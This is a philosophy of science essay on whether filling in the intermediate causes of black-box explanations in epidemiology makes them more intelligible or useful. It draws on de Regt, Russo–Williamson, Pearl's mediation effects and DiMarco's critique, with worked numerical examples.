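Ylikoski and de Regt agree that understanding is an ability. For Ylikoski, people show that they understand something by controlling it, predicting it or answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. De Regt has developed this idea into a fuller theory, which Lawler summarizes in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that fits the observations, does not contradict itself and draws on an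 intelligible theory.

He defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it. A theory may be easier to use because scientists can visualise it, because it describes causes, or because it brings many phenomena under a few principles. Different scientists need different qualities. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, but physicists had to give up this requirement when they developed quantum theory. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) use this variety to reconcile rival accounts of understanding, including the view that it comes from knowing causal mechanisms, which they treat as one of several aids to understanding.

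De Regt also offers a way to recognise an intelligible theory, a criterion he calls CIT1. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can see qualitatively what typically follows from it "without performing exact calculations".

Suppose Anna, whose balloon popped when she heated it with a hairdryer, knows the kinetic theory of gases, in which a gas consists of molecules that fly about and hit the walls of their container. She can reason that heating the air makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the rubber harder and more often, and the balloon swells. She can also tell that squeezing the balloon will raise the pressure, because the molecules have less room and hit the rubber more often. She can work out both results without numbers, so the theory is intelligible to her.

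But suppose Anna knows only the ideal gas law, pV = nRT. She can see from the equation, without using numbers, that if the temperature T rises while the volume V and the amount of gas n stay the same, the pressure p must rise too. So the law also passes CIT1, even though it leaves out the molecules. Lawler similarly objects that CIT1 commits de Regt to saying that people can gain understanding from a mere correlation.

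This matters for the mechanist view, because CIT1 gives no general reason to prefer a filled-in explanation. Knowing about the molecules does let Anna work out some things that she can't get from the gas law. At the same temperature, light molecules move faster than heavy ones, so she can predict that helium will leak through the rubber faster than air. She couldn't predict this from the gas law, which is the same for equal amounts of helium and air. But the extra knowledge makes the explanation more useful to her only if she cares about leaks.

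Lawler also objects that CIT1 is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might be intelligible in some other way. Another of Lawler's objections is that de Regt says understanding comes in degrees, but his definitions contain no way to measure them. People who fill in a black box usually claim that this makes the explanation more intelligible, and testing that claim requires a measure of degree.

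Newman thinks de Regt asks too much. To find the force of the air on a plane, an engineer adds up the pressure over its whole surface:

F = ∫ p **n** dA,

where p is the pressure on a small patch, **n** is the direction in which the air pushes on it, and dA is the patch's area. The lift is the part of F at right angles to the airflow. Newman says that a person can follow this explanation and understand why planes stay up without being able to derive anything from it herself.

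His example is a good objection to requiring that people be able to construct the full argument, but it is less effective against CIT1. If Newman's reader can tell that a plane will drop when the pressure under its wings falls far enough, she has recognized a consequence of the theory without calculating. If she can't tell that, it is doubtful that she understands why the plane stays up.

### From theories to single explanations

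De Regt defines intelligibility for theories. DiMarco's pragmatic intelligibility applies the idea to single causal explanations, such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

She has good reasons to make this change. Epidemiologists have few theories like those in physics, and Savitz was content to do without one. If only theories could be intelligible, we couldn't sensibly ask whether knowing about BPDE makes the link between smoking and cancer more intelligible. Other philosophers also apply the word to things besides theories. Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, applies it to a person's understanding and notes that others apply it to explanations. De Regt's own notion of a theory is loose, and the philosopher Kareem Khalifa has complained that even a rough collection of principles can count as a theory under it.

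But CIT1 does not work very well when applied to a single explanation instead of a theory. Almost anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer can infer, without calculating, that fewer people will get the disease if fewer people smoke, so the explanation meets the criterion easily, as would nearly any other causal claim. A physicist uses one theory to build many explanations, so her ability to foresee its consequences reveals a lot about what she can do with it. To learn whether people can use a single causal claim, we have to specify a task. The steps through BPDE may be essential to a chemist looking for a drug that prevents the damage, but useless to a doctor who wants to persuade a patient to quit.

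So DiMarco's extension seems sound as long as she specifies who is using the explanation and what for. But de Regt's evidence gives it little support. His detailed case studies all come from physics, and he admits that his account may not fit the social sciences, which parts of epidemiology resemble. He also writes about what communities of scientists understand, whereas DiMarco's question can be about one doctor or one official.

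### Useful but false

De Regt accepts that people can do a great deal with a false theory, and in *Scientific understanding* (2015) he argues that understanding depends crucially on intelligibility rather than truth. Wilkenfeld describes De Regt's examples. Economists often assume that people are perfectly rational, which is plainly false, yet it would be odd to deny that their models help anyone understand markets. Biologists study evolution in fruit flies partly because the flies are convenient, but the traits that make them convenient also make them untypical. De Regt even allows that the chemists who explained burning by a non-existent substance called phlogiston may have had some understanding of burning, though he adds that modern chemistry is now at least as useful for every purpose.

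Wilkenfeld replies with the case of Ptolemy and Copernicus. From Earth, planets sometimes seem to reverse direction against the stars. Copernicus correctly put the sun at the centre of the solar system, but at first his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Sixteenth-century astronomers could do little with either theory except make predictions. If understanding depends only on use, Ptolemy's followers understood the reversals better than Copernicus's did, and Wilkenfeld finds this hard to believe.

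Trout presents Ptolemy as a man misled by his confidence. This example raises a problem for replacing the feeling of understanding with a test of use, because an astronomer who ignored his feelings and asked which system gave better predictions would still have chosen Ptolemy's.

Wilkenfeld's other example is imaginary. People once tried to foretell the future by examining the livers of dead animals. Suppose that in some possible world this always works, and experts in the practice use detailed laws to predict correctly where Venus will appear in the sky. Suppose also that they are right purely by chance, because their laws have no connection with the planet. Wilkenfeld denies that these experts would understand Venus well, even though they could use their theory with great skill. He admits that intuitions about such a strange world may be unreliable, so the real case of Ptolemy carries more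 weight.

He concludes that we can assess a person's understanding in at least two separate ways, by how accurately it represents the world and by what it enables her to do. How much each matters depends on the context. Ability matters most for someone building a bridge, though a builder with a more accurate picture of the physics would understand the bridge better. Accuracy matters more for someone writing a textbook of theoretical physics.

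This proposal is more plausible than relying on either standard alone, but it depends heavily on context. When a more accurate theory is less useful, as with Copernicus, Wilkenfeld has no rule for weighing the gain in accuracy against the loss in usefulness.

His distinction is still helpful for thinking about black boxes, because adding steps doesn't automatically improve an explanation in either respect. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is already accurate, so adding true steps makes it more complete but no more accurate. Adding steps also creates more chances to be wrong, as Watson was when he proposed that amino acids fit into holes in RNA. The medical student who has memorised the chain through BPDE may have gained no new ability.

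### Misjudging what an explanation is good for

People can misjudge how useful an explanation is, as well as whether they understand it. The alchemist Paracelsus claimed to have discovered a "Universal Medicine" and to have cured leprosy, dropsy and cancer with it "more surely than one could believe". Trout quotes this as an example of misplaced confidence in an explanation, but Paracelsus was mainly boasting about what he could do with it.

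Trout also describes better evidence from research on interviews. Employers and university admissions officers often hold unstructured interviews because they think meeting candidates will help them choose. Simple statistical rules that ignore the interviews predict candidates' later performance better than the interviewers do. Interviewers have more detail and feel better informed, but they make less reliable predictions than they would have made without the interview, because irrelevant impressions dilute the useful information.

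This shows that people can strongly believe extra information helps them with a task when it makes them worse at it. It doesn't prove that people misjudge the value of intermediate causes, because an interview isn't an explanation. DiMarco calls the corresponding mistake about explanations "wishful intelligibility."

De Regt's definition allows for this mistake. He defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to helpful qualities, and they may overvalue a quality that helps only a little. Scientists in a community that prizes mechanisms will probably rate a filled-in explanation highly, whether or not they can do more with it. Their ratings alone would be poor evidence that filling in the steps works.

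Even so, usability has an advantage over the feeling of understanding, because other people can check it. A researcher can give one group of doctors a black-box explanation and another group a filled-in version, set both the same task, and compare the results. Such feedback is harder to get outside experiments. An employer, for example, never finds out how the candidates he rejected would have performed, so he can go on trusting his interviews for years.

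### Understanding as a skill

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, tries to say more exactly what kind of ability is involved. He thinks many abilities have nothing to do with understanding. Most people can see what is in front of them, but they did nothing to earn this ability, and a person with sharper eyesight doesn't thereby understand more. A radiologist's ability to find tumours in X-rays is different, and Stuart calls it a skill, because she learned it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she uses it.

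On Stuart's account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it, or its parts, reliably enough to achieve her goals, and she deserves credit for acquiring those skills. She may not be able to state her method. Stuart points to research on ecologists, who often developed these skills before anyone had spelled out their methods.

Stuart offers two versions of the account, an internalist one in which the person must also correctly recognise that she has the skills, and an externalist one without that requirement. He is thinking of people who underrate themselves, such as a skilled climate scientist whose experience of bias has damaged her confidence. The externalist version counts her as having pragmatic understanding, which is the more natural verdict because her doubts don't make her models worse. It also allows chemists who believed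 in phlogiston to have had pragmatic understanding of combustion, because they could skilfully produce and measure the reactions even though they misdescribed what they were doing.

Stuart argues that other kinds of understanding often depend on pragmatic understanding. De Regt, for example, holds that a theory is intelligible only to scientists with the skills to build models from it. But skill does not always depend on knowing the steps. Stuart says that a laboratory using AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold. The system's inner workings are too complex for its users to follow, but they can learn to use it well. He denies that AlphaFold itself has pragmatic understanding, because he thinks current AI systems aren't responsible for what they do.

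The requirement that understanding earn credit is the least helpful part of the account for judging explanations. If two doctors rely on the same explanation and give equally good advice, the explanation is equally useful to both, even if one of them learned to give that advice without effort. Stuart accepts that people can have a kind of pragmatic understanding that earns no praise, though he thinks it is less interesting in science.

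His way of comparing skills is more useful. He considers a skill better developed if it leads to more or better successes and keeps working when the surroundings change. By this measure, a doctor who can advise only patients like those in the original studies has less pragmatic understanding than one who can also tell which results will hold for patients from a different population.

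## The case that intermediate causes show where a relationship will hold

The main practical argument for filling in the steps of a black-box explanation is that someone who knows them can work out where the relationship will hold. Doctors often treat people unlike the patients in the original studies. Trials tend to leave out pregnant women and people who are very old or very ill, and much of the evidence that a chemical causes cancer comes from rats and mice. So doctors and officials have to extrapolate, or infer what will happen in one population from what researchers found in another. With only a black-box explanation, they have little idea which differences between the two populations matter.

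### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argue that medical researchers base causal claims on evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. A correlation in a sample can support the claim that a cause has its effect in the population sampled. They think researchers also need a plausible mechanism to extend the claim beyond that population.

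Philosophers now use "Russo–Williamson thesis" for a stricter claim about what it takes to establish a cause. Williamson (2019) says in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that researchers normally have to establish both that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other likely causes, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. He requires both because correlations can also come from chance, bias or a common cause nobody thought of. For example, the largest study of mobile phones and cancer found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, as did a large Swedish study. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses possible causes of cancer, judged the evidence of a mechanism to be weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not regard phones as an established cause.

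Smoking is the obvious counterexample to the Russo–Williamson thesis. Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, notes that Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking caused lung cancer, after considering whether a common cause could explain the correlation. It also suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places, which Wilde thinks would have been inappropriate if the causal claim had not been established. The philosopher Donald Gillies has weakened the thesis to fit this case, so that the mechanism only has to be plausible. Wilde objects that the thesis's defenders believe a causal claim explains a patient's illness by pointing to a real mechanism, and a plausible mechanism may not be real. He proposes a way to keep both the strong thesis and the smoking example.

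Defenders can also reply that the population studies of smokers had already established that some mechanism existed. This reply depends on a clarification by the philosopher Phyllis Illari, which *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) adopts. The thesis requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, but the two need not come from different kinds of evidence. A large, well-run randomised trial can show that a drug and recovery are correlated, and if it makes every other explanation of the correlation implausible, it is also evidence that some mechanism links them. Wilde doubts that the smoking studies established that a mechanism existed, because they revealed so little about what it was.

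Illari's clarification makes the thesis easier to defend but weaker as an argument for filling in the steps. Williamson says researchers have to establish only that a mechanism exists, and they can sometimes do that without identifying any of its steps. Someone could therefore satisfy the thesis and still have a black-box explanation. Extrapolation requires more, because knowing only that a drug works through some mechanism in one population is little help in judging whether it will work in another.

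### From animals to people

The simplest rule for extrapolating is to assume that a result will carry over if the two populations are alike in every way that affects it. Williamson discusses two problems with this rule, which the philosopher Daniel Steel raised in a 2008 book. First, rats and people are never alike in every relevant way. Second, to find out whether they are alike, researchers might first have to find out what the chemical does to people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this second problem the extrapolator's circle.

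His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the chemical causes cancer in rats. They then compare rats with people only at the steps where the two species are most likely to differ. For example, they might check whether the same enzymes process the chemical and turn it into the same products. Researchers can often make these comparisons with human cells or tissue, without waiting decades to see who develops a tumour.

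IARC used similar reasoning for benzo[a]pyrene, the compound in smoke that the body converts into BPDE. It found no studies that had measured both people's exposure to benzo[a]pyrene and their cancer rates. It still concluded that the compound causes cancer in people, because it had excellent animal studies, detailed knowledge of the steps leading to cancer in animals, and strong evidence that the steps in humans were similar.

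IARC treated d-limonene, a compound found in citrus peel, differently. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, and again there were no human studies. But the rats' kidney damage depends on a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the result to people. Someone who knew only that each compound caused cancer in laboratory animals would have no reason to treat the two differently.

Researchers can extrapolate without knowing any steps by starting with a strong trial in one population and checking that weaker studies in the other population are consistent with it. Williamson objects that weak studies are poor evidence that two populations are alike, so this method would produce many mistakes. It also couldn't have been used for benzo[a]pyrene, because there were no human studies to check.

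DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, is a less encouraging case for Williamson's side. By 1982 researchers had established that it caused cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the danger to people, because new evidence suggested that DEHP caused liver tumours in rats and mice by a process not relevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had evidence of other pathways, some relevant to humans, and IARC raised the rating again. Williamson uses the case to show that IARC's verdicts follow the evidence about mechanisms, but in 2000 that evidence seems to have led IARC in the wrong direction. Finding that one pathway is absent in people doesn't show that a chemical is safe for them, because it may act through another.

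Researchers can make the opposite mistake when they find that a pathway is present. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol caused atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries, in rabbits. He had good evidence that the same mechanism existed in people. But dietary cholesterol did not have this effect in rats and various other non-herbivores, which suggested that something in their bodies counteracted it, and people might have had the same protection.

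Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, set two conditions for extrapolating. The target population must have a sufficiently similar mechanism, and it must not have other mechanisms that cancel out the effect. The second condition is usually harder to check, because researchers may not know what to look for.

Jeremy Howick, a critic of the thesis, and his colleagues doubt that comparing mechanisms escapes Steel's circle. If researchers know enough about people to confirm that the mechanisms match, they may already know enough not to need the animal studies. Williamson replies that evidence can show that two mechanisms are similar without establishing the effect by itself. The benzo[a]pyrene case supports him, since knowing how human cells process the compound would not have shown how often it leads to tumours. However, Steel's method still requires researchers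 to judge which steps are likely to differ, and they can get this wrong.

Filling in the steps is a good way to extrapolate, but it is not always necessary. The philosopher Francesco Guala gives the example of auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which economists studied with the help of laboratory experiments. He argues, and Williamson accepts, that large parts of the mechanism could stay "black boxed" as long as there were good reasons to think they worked the same way in the laboratory and in the real auctions. Researchers can also infer that mechanisms are similar because two species are closely related, or because the same result has turned up in many different species.

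### Which steps are worth knowing

In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a programme reduced malnutrition among children partly by teaching pregnant women about nutrition. A similar programme in Bangladesh failed. Mothers in Tamil Nadu decided what their children ate, but in Bangladesh the mother-in-law often decided, and nobody had taught her about nutrition. Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, use this well-known example to show how knowing the steps can help people apply a policy in a new place.

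They regard evidence of mechanisms as evidence about the causal pathway between a policy and its outcome. They disagree with those who treat it as a special kind of evidence, distinct from statistical evidence and produced mainly by laboratory experiments and case studies. Each link in the pathway is a causal relationship, which researchers can study with a survey, an experiment or a randomised trial. For example, a trial could measure whether teaching mothers changed what their children ate. This view goes further than Illari's clarification, because it treats the search for mechanisms as a search for more causal relationships of the ordinary sort.

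Marchionni and Reijula also have a test for which steps are worth investigating. Evidence about a step is valuable to policymakers insofar as it helps them judge under what conditions the policy will keep working. By this test, it was well worth knowing who decided what children ate in Tamil Nadu, but probably not the chemistry of how children digest rice, which is much the same in Bangladesh. This test is a better guide to where to stop than the mechanists' advice to stop wherever one's field usually does.

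The test is harder to apply when nobody knows which steps are the right ones. People tend to stick with whatever option they get by default, so a government can increase retirement saving by enrolling workers automatically. Researchers have suggested at least three reasons:

- People may want to avoid the effort of deciding. The effect could then fade as workers find out how much they would rather spend now.
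- They may take the default as a recommendation, in which case it should work less well where people distrust the government.
- They may treat the default as their starting point and dislike the loss of future security more than they like the extra money now.

An experiment showing that automatic enrolment works in one country is compatible with all three explanations, but they predict different results in other countries and later years.

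Knowing the steps can also help doctors predict which patients a drug will harm. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, about 5 percent of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a severe reaction, and doctors at first could not predict who would. Researchers noticed that similar reactions to other drugs seemed to involve the molecules that display foreign substances to the immune system. These molecules vary from person to person, and in 2002 the researchers reported that only people with one genetic variant, HLA-B*5701, had the reaction to abacavir. Doctors now test patients for the variant, and the reaction has become much rarer.

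This is one of the best cases for filling in the steps, although a doctor who orders the test only needs to know which result rules out abacavir.

### Direct and indirect effects

Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, argues that studying what lies between X and Y helps us better predict whether X would still cause Y in different circumstances. In the simplest case, X affects Y only through a single mediator, so X will stop affecting Y if something holds the mediator fixed. Weinberger thinks this knowledge accounts for much of what mechanists value in discovering a mechanism's components. It doesn't matter whether anyone calls the mediators "components" or places them at a lower level.

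Most causes work in more than one way. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical they produce in the blood. They also lower the risk by preventing pregnancy, which can cause clots. Whether the pills raise or lower the risk overall depends on which path is stronger. Among women who could not become pregnant anyway, the pills would only raise the risk.

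Weinberger separates such paths with definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. He imagines a drug that lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure. Its developers suspect that it lowers cholesterol more in people with higher blood pressure. They are considering a second drug to prevent the rise in blood pressure, and they want to know whether the first drug would still work.

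Let X be 1 if a patient takes the cholesterol drug and 0 if not. Let M, the mediator, be the patient's blood pressure, and let Y be the fall in cholesterol. The total effect of the drug is the difference in Y between taking it and not taking it, when blood pressure is allowed to change in response.

The natural direct effect is the difference the drug would make if each patient's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the difference it would make to change each patient's blood pressure to what it would have been with the drug, without giving the drug. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because they use the values blood pressure would take with or without the drug, rather than an arbitrary value.

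To see how this works, suppose that M is 1 if blood pressure is raised and 0 if it is normal, and that, with invented numbers,

M = X, and Y = 10X + 20XM.

So the drug always raises blood pressure. It lowers cholesterol by 10 points by itself and by another 20 if blood pressure is raised. The three effects are:

- **Total effect:** with the drug, X and M are both 1, so Y = 10 + 20 = 30. Without it, Y = 0. The difference is 30.
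- **Natural direct effect:** with the drug but normal blood pressure, X = 1 and M = 0, so Y = 10. The difference from 0 is 10.
- **Natural indirect effect:** with raised blood pressure but no drug, X = 0 and M = 1, so Y = 0. The difference is 0.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 10, but the total effect is 30. The missing 20 points require both the drug and raised blood pressure. If a patient already taking the drug stayed on it but her blood pressure returned to normal, her benefit would fall from 30 to 10, so the natural indirect effect of stopping the drug is –20. Pearl proved that the total effect of starting a treatment equals the direct effect of starting it minus the indirect effect of stopping it, which here is 10 – (–20) = 30.

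### What the drug's designers learn

A trial of the cholesterol drug alone would find the total effect of 30, but drugs that work in different ways could all give this result. In each row below, the drug always raises blood pressure.

| How cholesterol falls | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 30X | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Y = 10X + 20XM | 30 | 10 | 0 |
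| Y = 30M | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the second drug only prevented the rise in blood pressure, the remaining benefit would be the natural direct effect. The designers would keep the whole benefit in the first row, a third of it in the second and none in the third. Weinberger says they should develop the second drug only if the direct effect isn't zero. In the second row, they would also have to decide whether a fall of 10 with normal blood pressure is better than a fall of 30 with raised blood pressure.

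The indirect effect can be zero even when blood pressure matters to how a drug works. It is zero in both of the first two rows, but in the second row, preventing the rise in blood pressure would deprive patients of two-thirds of the benefit.

The same equations predict what the drug will do in other populations. It will lower cholesterol by 10 in patients whose existing medication keeps their blood pressure normal, and by 30 in patients whose blood pressure is already raised. In a population where the drug raises blood pressure in only half the patients, the average fall will be 20. Someone who knew only the trial result would have expected a fall of 30 in all three cases.

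In the last of these populations, the natural direct effect is 10, as in the trial. Weinberger reports that, in general, this effect stays the same between populations that differ in how the treatment changes the mediator, as long as the mediator would have the same value in both without the treatment.

These predictions assume that Y = 10X + 20XM also holds in the new population. If diet or genes change how the drug lowers cholesterol, the predictions could all be wrong. Adding blood pressure to the explanation therefore replaces the question of whether the overall relationship is stable with the question of whether each link is. This helps if the links are easier to check, and one of them is, because doctors can find out within weeks whether the drug raises blood pressure in a new group of patients.

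*Causal Inference Across Populations* (Weinberger 2015) illustrates this with former prisoners. Suppose having a job makes them less likely to reoffend, but only because it gives them more money. Officials in another city could then check whether local wages are high enough to make a difference. That would remove one source of uncertainty, though they still wouldn't be sure how much the money would reduce crime.

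In reality, a job also leaves people with less free time and may raise their self-esteem, and researchers might not know about every such path. The paths can also interact. More money might keep a busy person out of trouble but help someone with more free time buy drugs. Weinberger answers that researchers don't have to measure a variable on every path. If they measure money, the direct effect covers all the other paths together, including any they don't know about.

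### Why mediation is hard to study

To measure the total effect of the cholesterol drug, researchers can randomly assign who takes it and compare the two groups. Separating the direct and indirect effects requires further assumptions. Weinberger uses models in which the unmeasured causes of one variable do not also affect the others. Randomly assigning the drug doesn't guarantee this, because other things still affect blood pressure. If people who exercise less have both higher blood pressure and higher cholesterol, researchers could mistake an effect of exercise for an effect of blood pressure. The models also exclude feedback, such as high cholesterol gradually damaging the arteries and raising blood pressure.

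Researchers could try to solve the first problem by running an experiment on blood pressure too. But they would need a treatment that changed blood pressure without affecting cholesterol in any other way, and some blood pressure drugs affect cholesterol. They also can't observe the natural effects in a single patient, because once she takes the drug, they can't measure what her blood pressure would have been at that moment without it.

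The political scientists Donald Green, Shang Ha and John Bullock argued in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments* (2010) that mediation is harder to establish than most social scientists suppose. They wrote that the usual statistical methods were flawed and that even sophisticated experiments could not identify mediators without strong assumptions. They thought that establishing a causal pathway would normally take a long programme of experiments.

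Even with perfect experiments, differences between patients can make the estimated indirect effect wrong. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure in half of patients, but blood pressure has no effect on their cholesterol. In the other half, raising blood pressure would lower cholesterol by 40 points, but the drug doesn't raise it. One experiment would correctly show that the drug raises blood pressure in half of patients, and another that raising blood pressure lowers cholesterol by 20 points on average. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 10 points, but the drug doesn't lower cholesterol through blood pressure in any patient.

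Mistakes about intermediate causes have led to deaths. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to have an irregular heartbeat and more likely to die suddenly. Doctors assumed that the irregular heartbeats led to the sudden deaths, so they prescribed drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats. A trial published in 1991 found that the drugs increased deaths. Experts had also advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts to keep them from choking on vomit, and later studies showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths.

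Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many such cases people had accepted a persuasive story about a mechanism without properly checking the evidence for it. They say there was little reason to think that preventing irregular heartbeats with the heart drugs would prevent deaths. This is a fair defence of good evidence about mechanisms, but doctors did find the story convincing, and DiMarco objects to filling in partly because people overestimate how much knowing the steps will help them. The 1991 trial exposed the mistake by comparing how many patients died with and without the drugs, which did not require knowing how the drugs worked.

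## The case for leaving some black boxes closed

Knowing the steps helped doctors predict who would react badly to abacavir and helped IARC decide which animal results applied to people. DiMarco argues in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* that the steps can also mislead people about where a relationship will hold. Watson was wrong about proteins because he believed in a step that wasn't real, but DiMarco's argument applies even when every link in the chain is a real causal relationship.

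### Two ways to misjudge stability

DiMarco's argument is about pragmatic intelligibility, or how useful an explanation is to particular people. It has four premises:

1. An explanation of a disease is more useful to doctors and officials if it helps them judge how stable the causal relationship is.
2. A causal chain holds only in conditions where all of its links hold.
3. The cause may also affect the disease through pathways outside the chain, so people who consider only the chain can underestimate how stable the whole relationship is.
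4. Researchers often establish the links in separate studies, which may have no measured background conditions in common, so people who see good evidence for every link can overestimate how stable the relationship is.

She concludes that adding intermediate causes is an unreliable guide to whether an explanation will be useful.

The premise about chains comes from Woodward. Striking a match heats its tip, and the heat lights the match. The first link fails if the striking surface has worn smooth, and the second fails if there is no oxygen. A chain therefore can't be more stable than its least stable link, and it is usually less stable, because each link has its own ways of failing.

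Even when every link in a causal chain is real, the first event may not cause the last. For example, neurotransmitter raises a neuron's voltage, and a high enough voltage makes the neuron release neurotransmitter of its own. But a tiny amount of neurotransmitter won't raise the voltage past the threshold, so the neuron releases none.

A chain can make a relationship look less stable than it is. For example, someone who knew only about BPDE might expect smoking to be safe for people whose cells repaired all BPDE damage. But smoking also seems to cause mutations through oxidative damage, so these people could still get lung cancer.

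The opposite mistake comes from what DiMarco calls piecemeal causal inference, building a causal chain from links established in separate studies. One team might study the first link in a city's residents, another the second link in rats, and a third the last link in cells in a dish. Even if every study were flawless, no one would have checked whether all the links ever hold in the same place.

The two errors could roughly cancel out in a particular case, but a person who knows only the chain can't tell which error is larger.

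### An example with ten cities

Suppose a pollutant causes a disease in some cities but not others, depending on things like diet and climate. In cities 1 to 8, the pollutant inflames people's lungs (link A). In cities 5 to 10, inflamed lungs lead to the disease (link B). The pollutant also causes the disease by damaging blood vessels, but only in cities 1 to 4 and 9.

| City | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
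|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 8 |
| Link B | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Chain (A and B) | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 4 |
| Second pathway | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – | 5 |
| Whole relationship | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | 9 |

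The chain holds in only four cities, but the pollutant causes the disease in nine. An official in city 2 who knew all about the chain would see that inflammation doesn't lead to the disease there. She might wrongly decide that her city could ignore the pollutant.

No city in this example has both pathways, so they can't cancel each other. Where two pathways operate together, they can work against each other, as the two effects of birth control pills on blood clots do. Adding a second pathway could then make the relationship hold in fewer places.

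Suppose one team studies link A in cities 1 to 4, and another studies link B in cities 9 and 10. Each team finds its link in every city it studies. Someone who combined the results would have evidence from six cities that the pollutant causes the disease by inflaming the lungs, even though the chain doesn't hold in any of them.

Researchers may also know roughly how widely each link holds without knowing exactly where. If they know only that link A holds in 8 of the ten cities and link B in 6, they can't work out that the chain holds in 4. Link A fails in two cities. If link B fails in both of those too, the chain holds in 6 cities. If link B fails in just one of them, the chain holds in 5, and if it fails in neither, the chain holds in 4. In general, if one link holds in *a* of *n* settings and the other in *b*, then

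max(0, *a* + *b* – *n*) ≤ settings where both hold ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Longer chains leave more uncertainty about where the whole chain holds. If five links each hold in eight of ten cities, all five could hold in anywhere from none to eight of the cities. If the links fail independently, the chain will hold in about three cities on average, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

Extra detail can even leave people knowing less about stability. Suppose researchers studying 10 cities split link A into two smaller steps and find that each step holds in 8 cities. Both steps hold in the same 8 cities, so link A holds in 8. But someone who knows only the totals for the two steps can infer just that link A holds in at least 6. Someone who had left link A as a black box and counted the cities where it held would know the exact number.

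### From neighbourhoods to breast cancer

DiMarco's own case is a model of breast cancer from a research centre at the University of Chicago. White women in the United States are more likely than black women to develop breast cancer, but black women are more likely to die of it. *Targeting Health Disparities* (Gehlert, Sohmer and colleagues, 2008) tries to explain this difference with a chain of causes that starts in the neighbourhood and ends inside the cell.

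In the first link, crime, dilapidated housing and fractured communities make women isolated and depressed. The evidence comes from 230 black women in Chicago who had recently been diagnosed with breast cancer. Researchers interviewed them at home, surveyed nearby buildings and matched their addresses to public data.

In the second link, isolation and depression change how the body releases stress hormones. Gehlert and colleagues report this association in the Chicago women. They also cite earlier research on the physical effects of loneliness, including a study of medical students.

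The last link runs from stress hormones to tumours. A hormone enters the cell and binds to a receptor, and the two move into the nucleus, where they switch on a biochemical pathway that helps tumour cells survive. Experiments on rodents support this link. Rodents kept alone from weaning became vigilant and developed mammary tumours that were larger and appeared much earlier than those of rodents kept in groups. They also released more stress hormone when alarmed, which Gehlert and colleagues say "raises the possibility" that the hormone accounts for some of the tumour growth.

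They think the whole process may lead to more triple-negative cancers, which lack three receptors found on many other breast cancers. These tumours are unusually aggressive, often appear before menopause and are more common in black women.

They write that such a model has the advantage of letting people predict how a change at one level will affect the levels below it. If the chain is right, making neighbourhoods safer and more sociable should reduce deaths from breast cancer. They suggest creating places for neighbours to meet and dealing with vacant buildings, and mention a Chicago programme that placed twenty neglected properties under a receiver in its first three years.

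This chain could lead someone to overestimate stability. A rodent that has lived alone in a cage since weaning is much more isolated than a woman who stays indoors because her street is dangerous, so isolation might affect tumours in the rodent but not in her. The 230 women can't settle this, because all of them already had breast cancer. Comparing them could show whether the more isolated women had different hormones or tumours, but not whether isolation had made them more likely to get cancer.

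The Chicago researchers' work was less piecemeal than it could have been. One project studied the women's tumours and another studied the same women's social lives, so these parts of the chain share background conditions.

The chain could also lead someone to underestimate how stable the link between neighbourhood and breast cancer deaths is. Gehlert and colleagues point out that clinics in mostly black areas are less likely to offer prompt, up-to-date screening and more likely to misread mammograms. Fast-growing tumours are especially dangerous if doctors find them late. So a neighbourhood can affect whether a woman dies of breast cancer without affecting her hormones. An official who relied on the chain might expect a poor but close-knit neighbourhood to have no problem, even if its clinic missed half the tumours.

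Gehlert and colleagues acknowledge that their chain is incomplete, writing that "no doubt other pathways will be identified". But they end by saying that their approach will let people choose where to intervene "knowing how the resulting change will affect downstream factors". The evidence they describe doesn't support that much confidence, since it includes no trial in which anyone improved a neighbourhood and then counted cancer cases.

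### Wishful intelligibility

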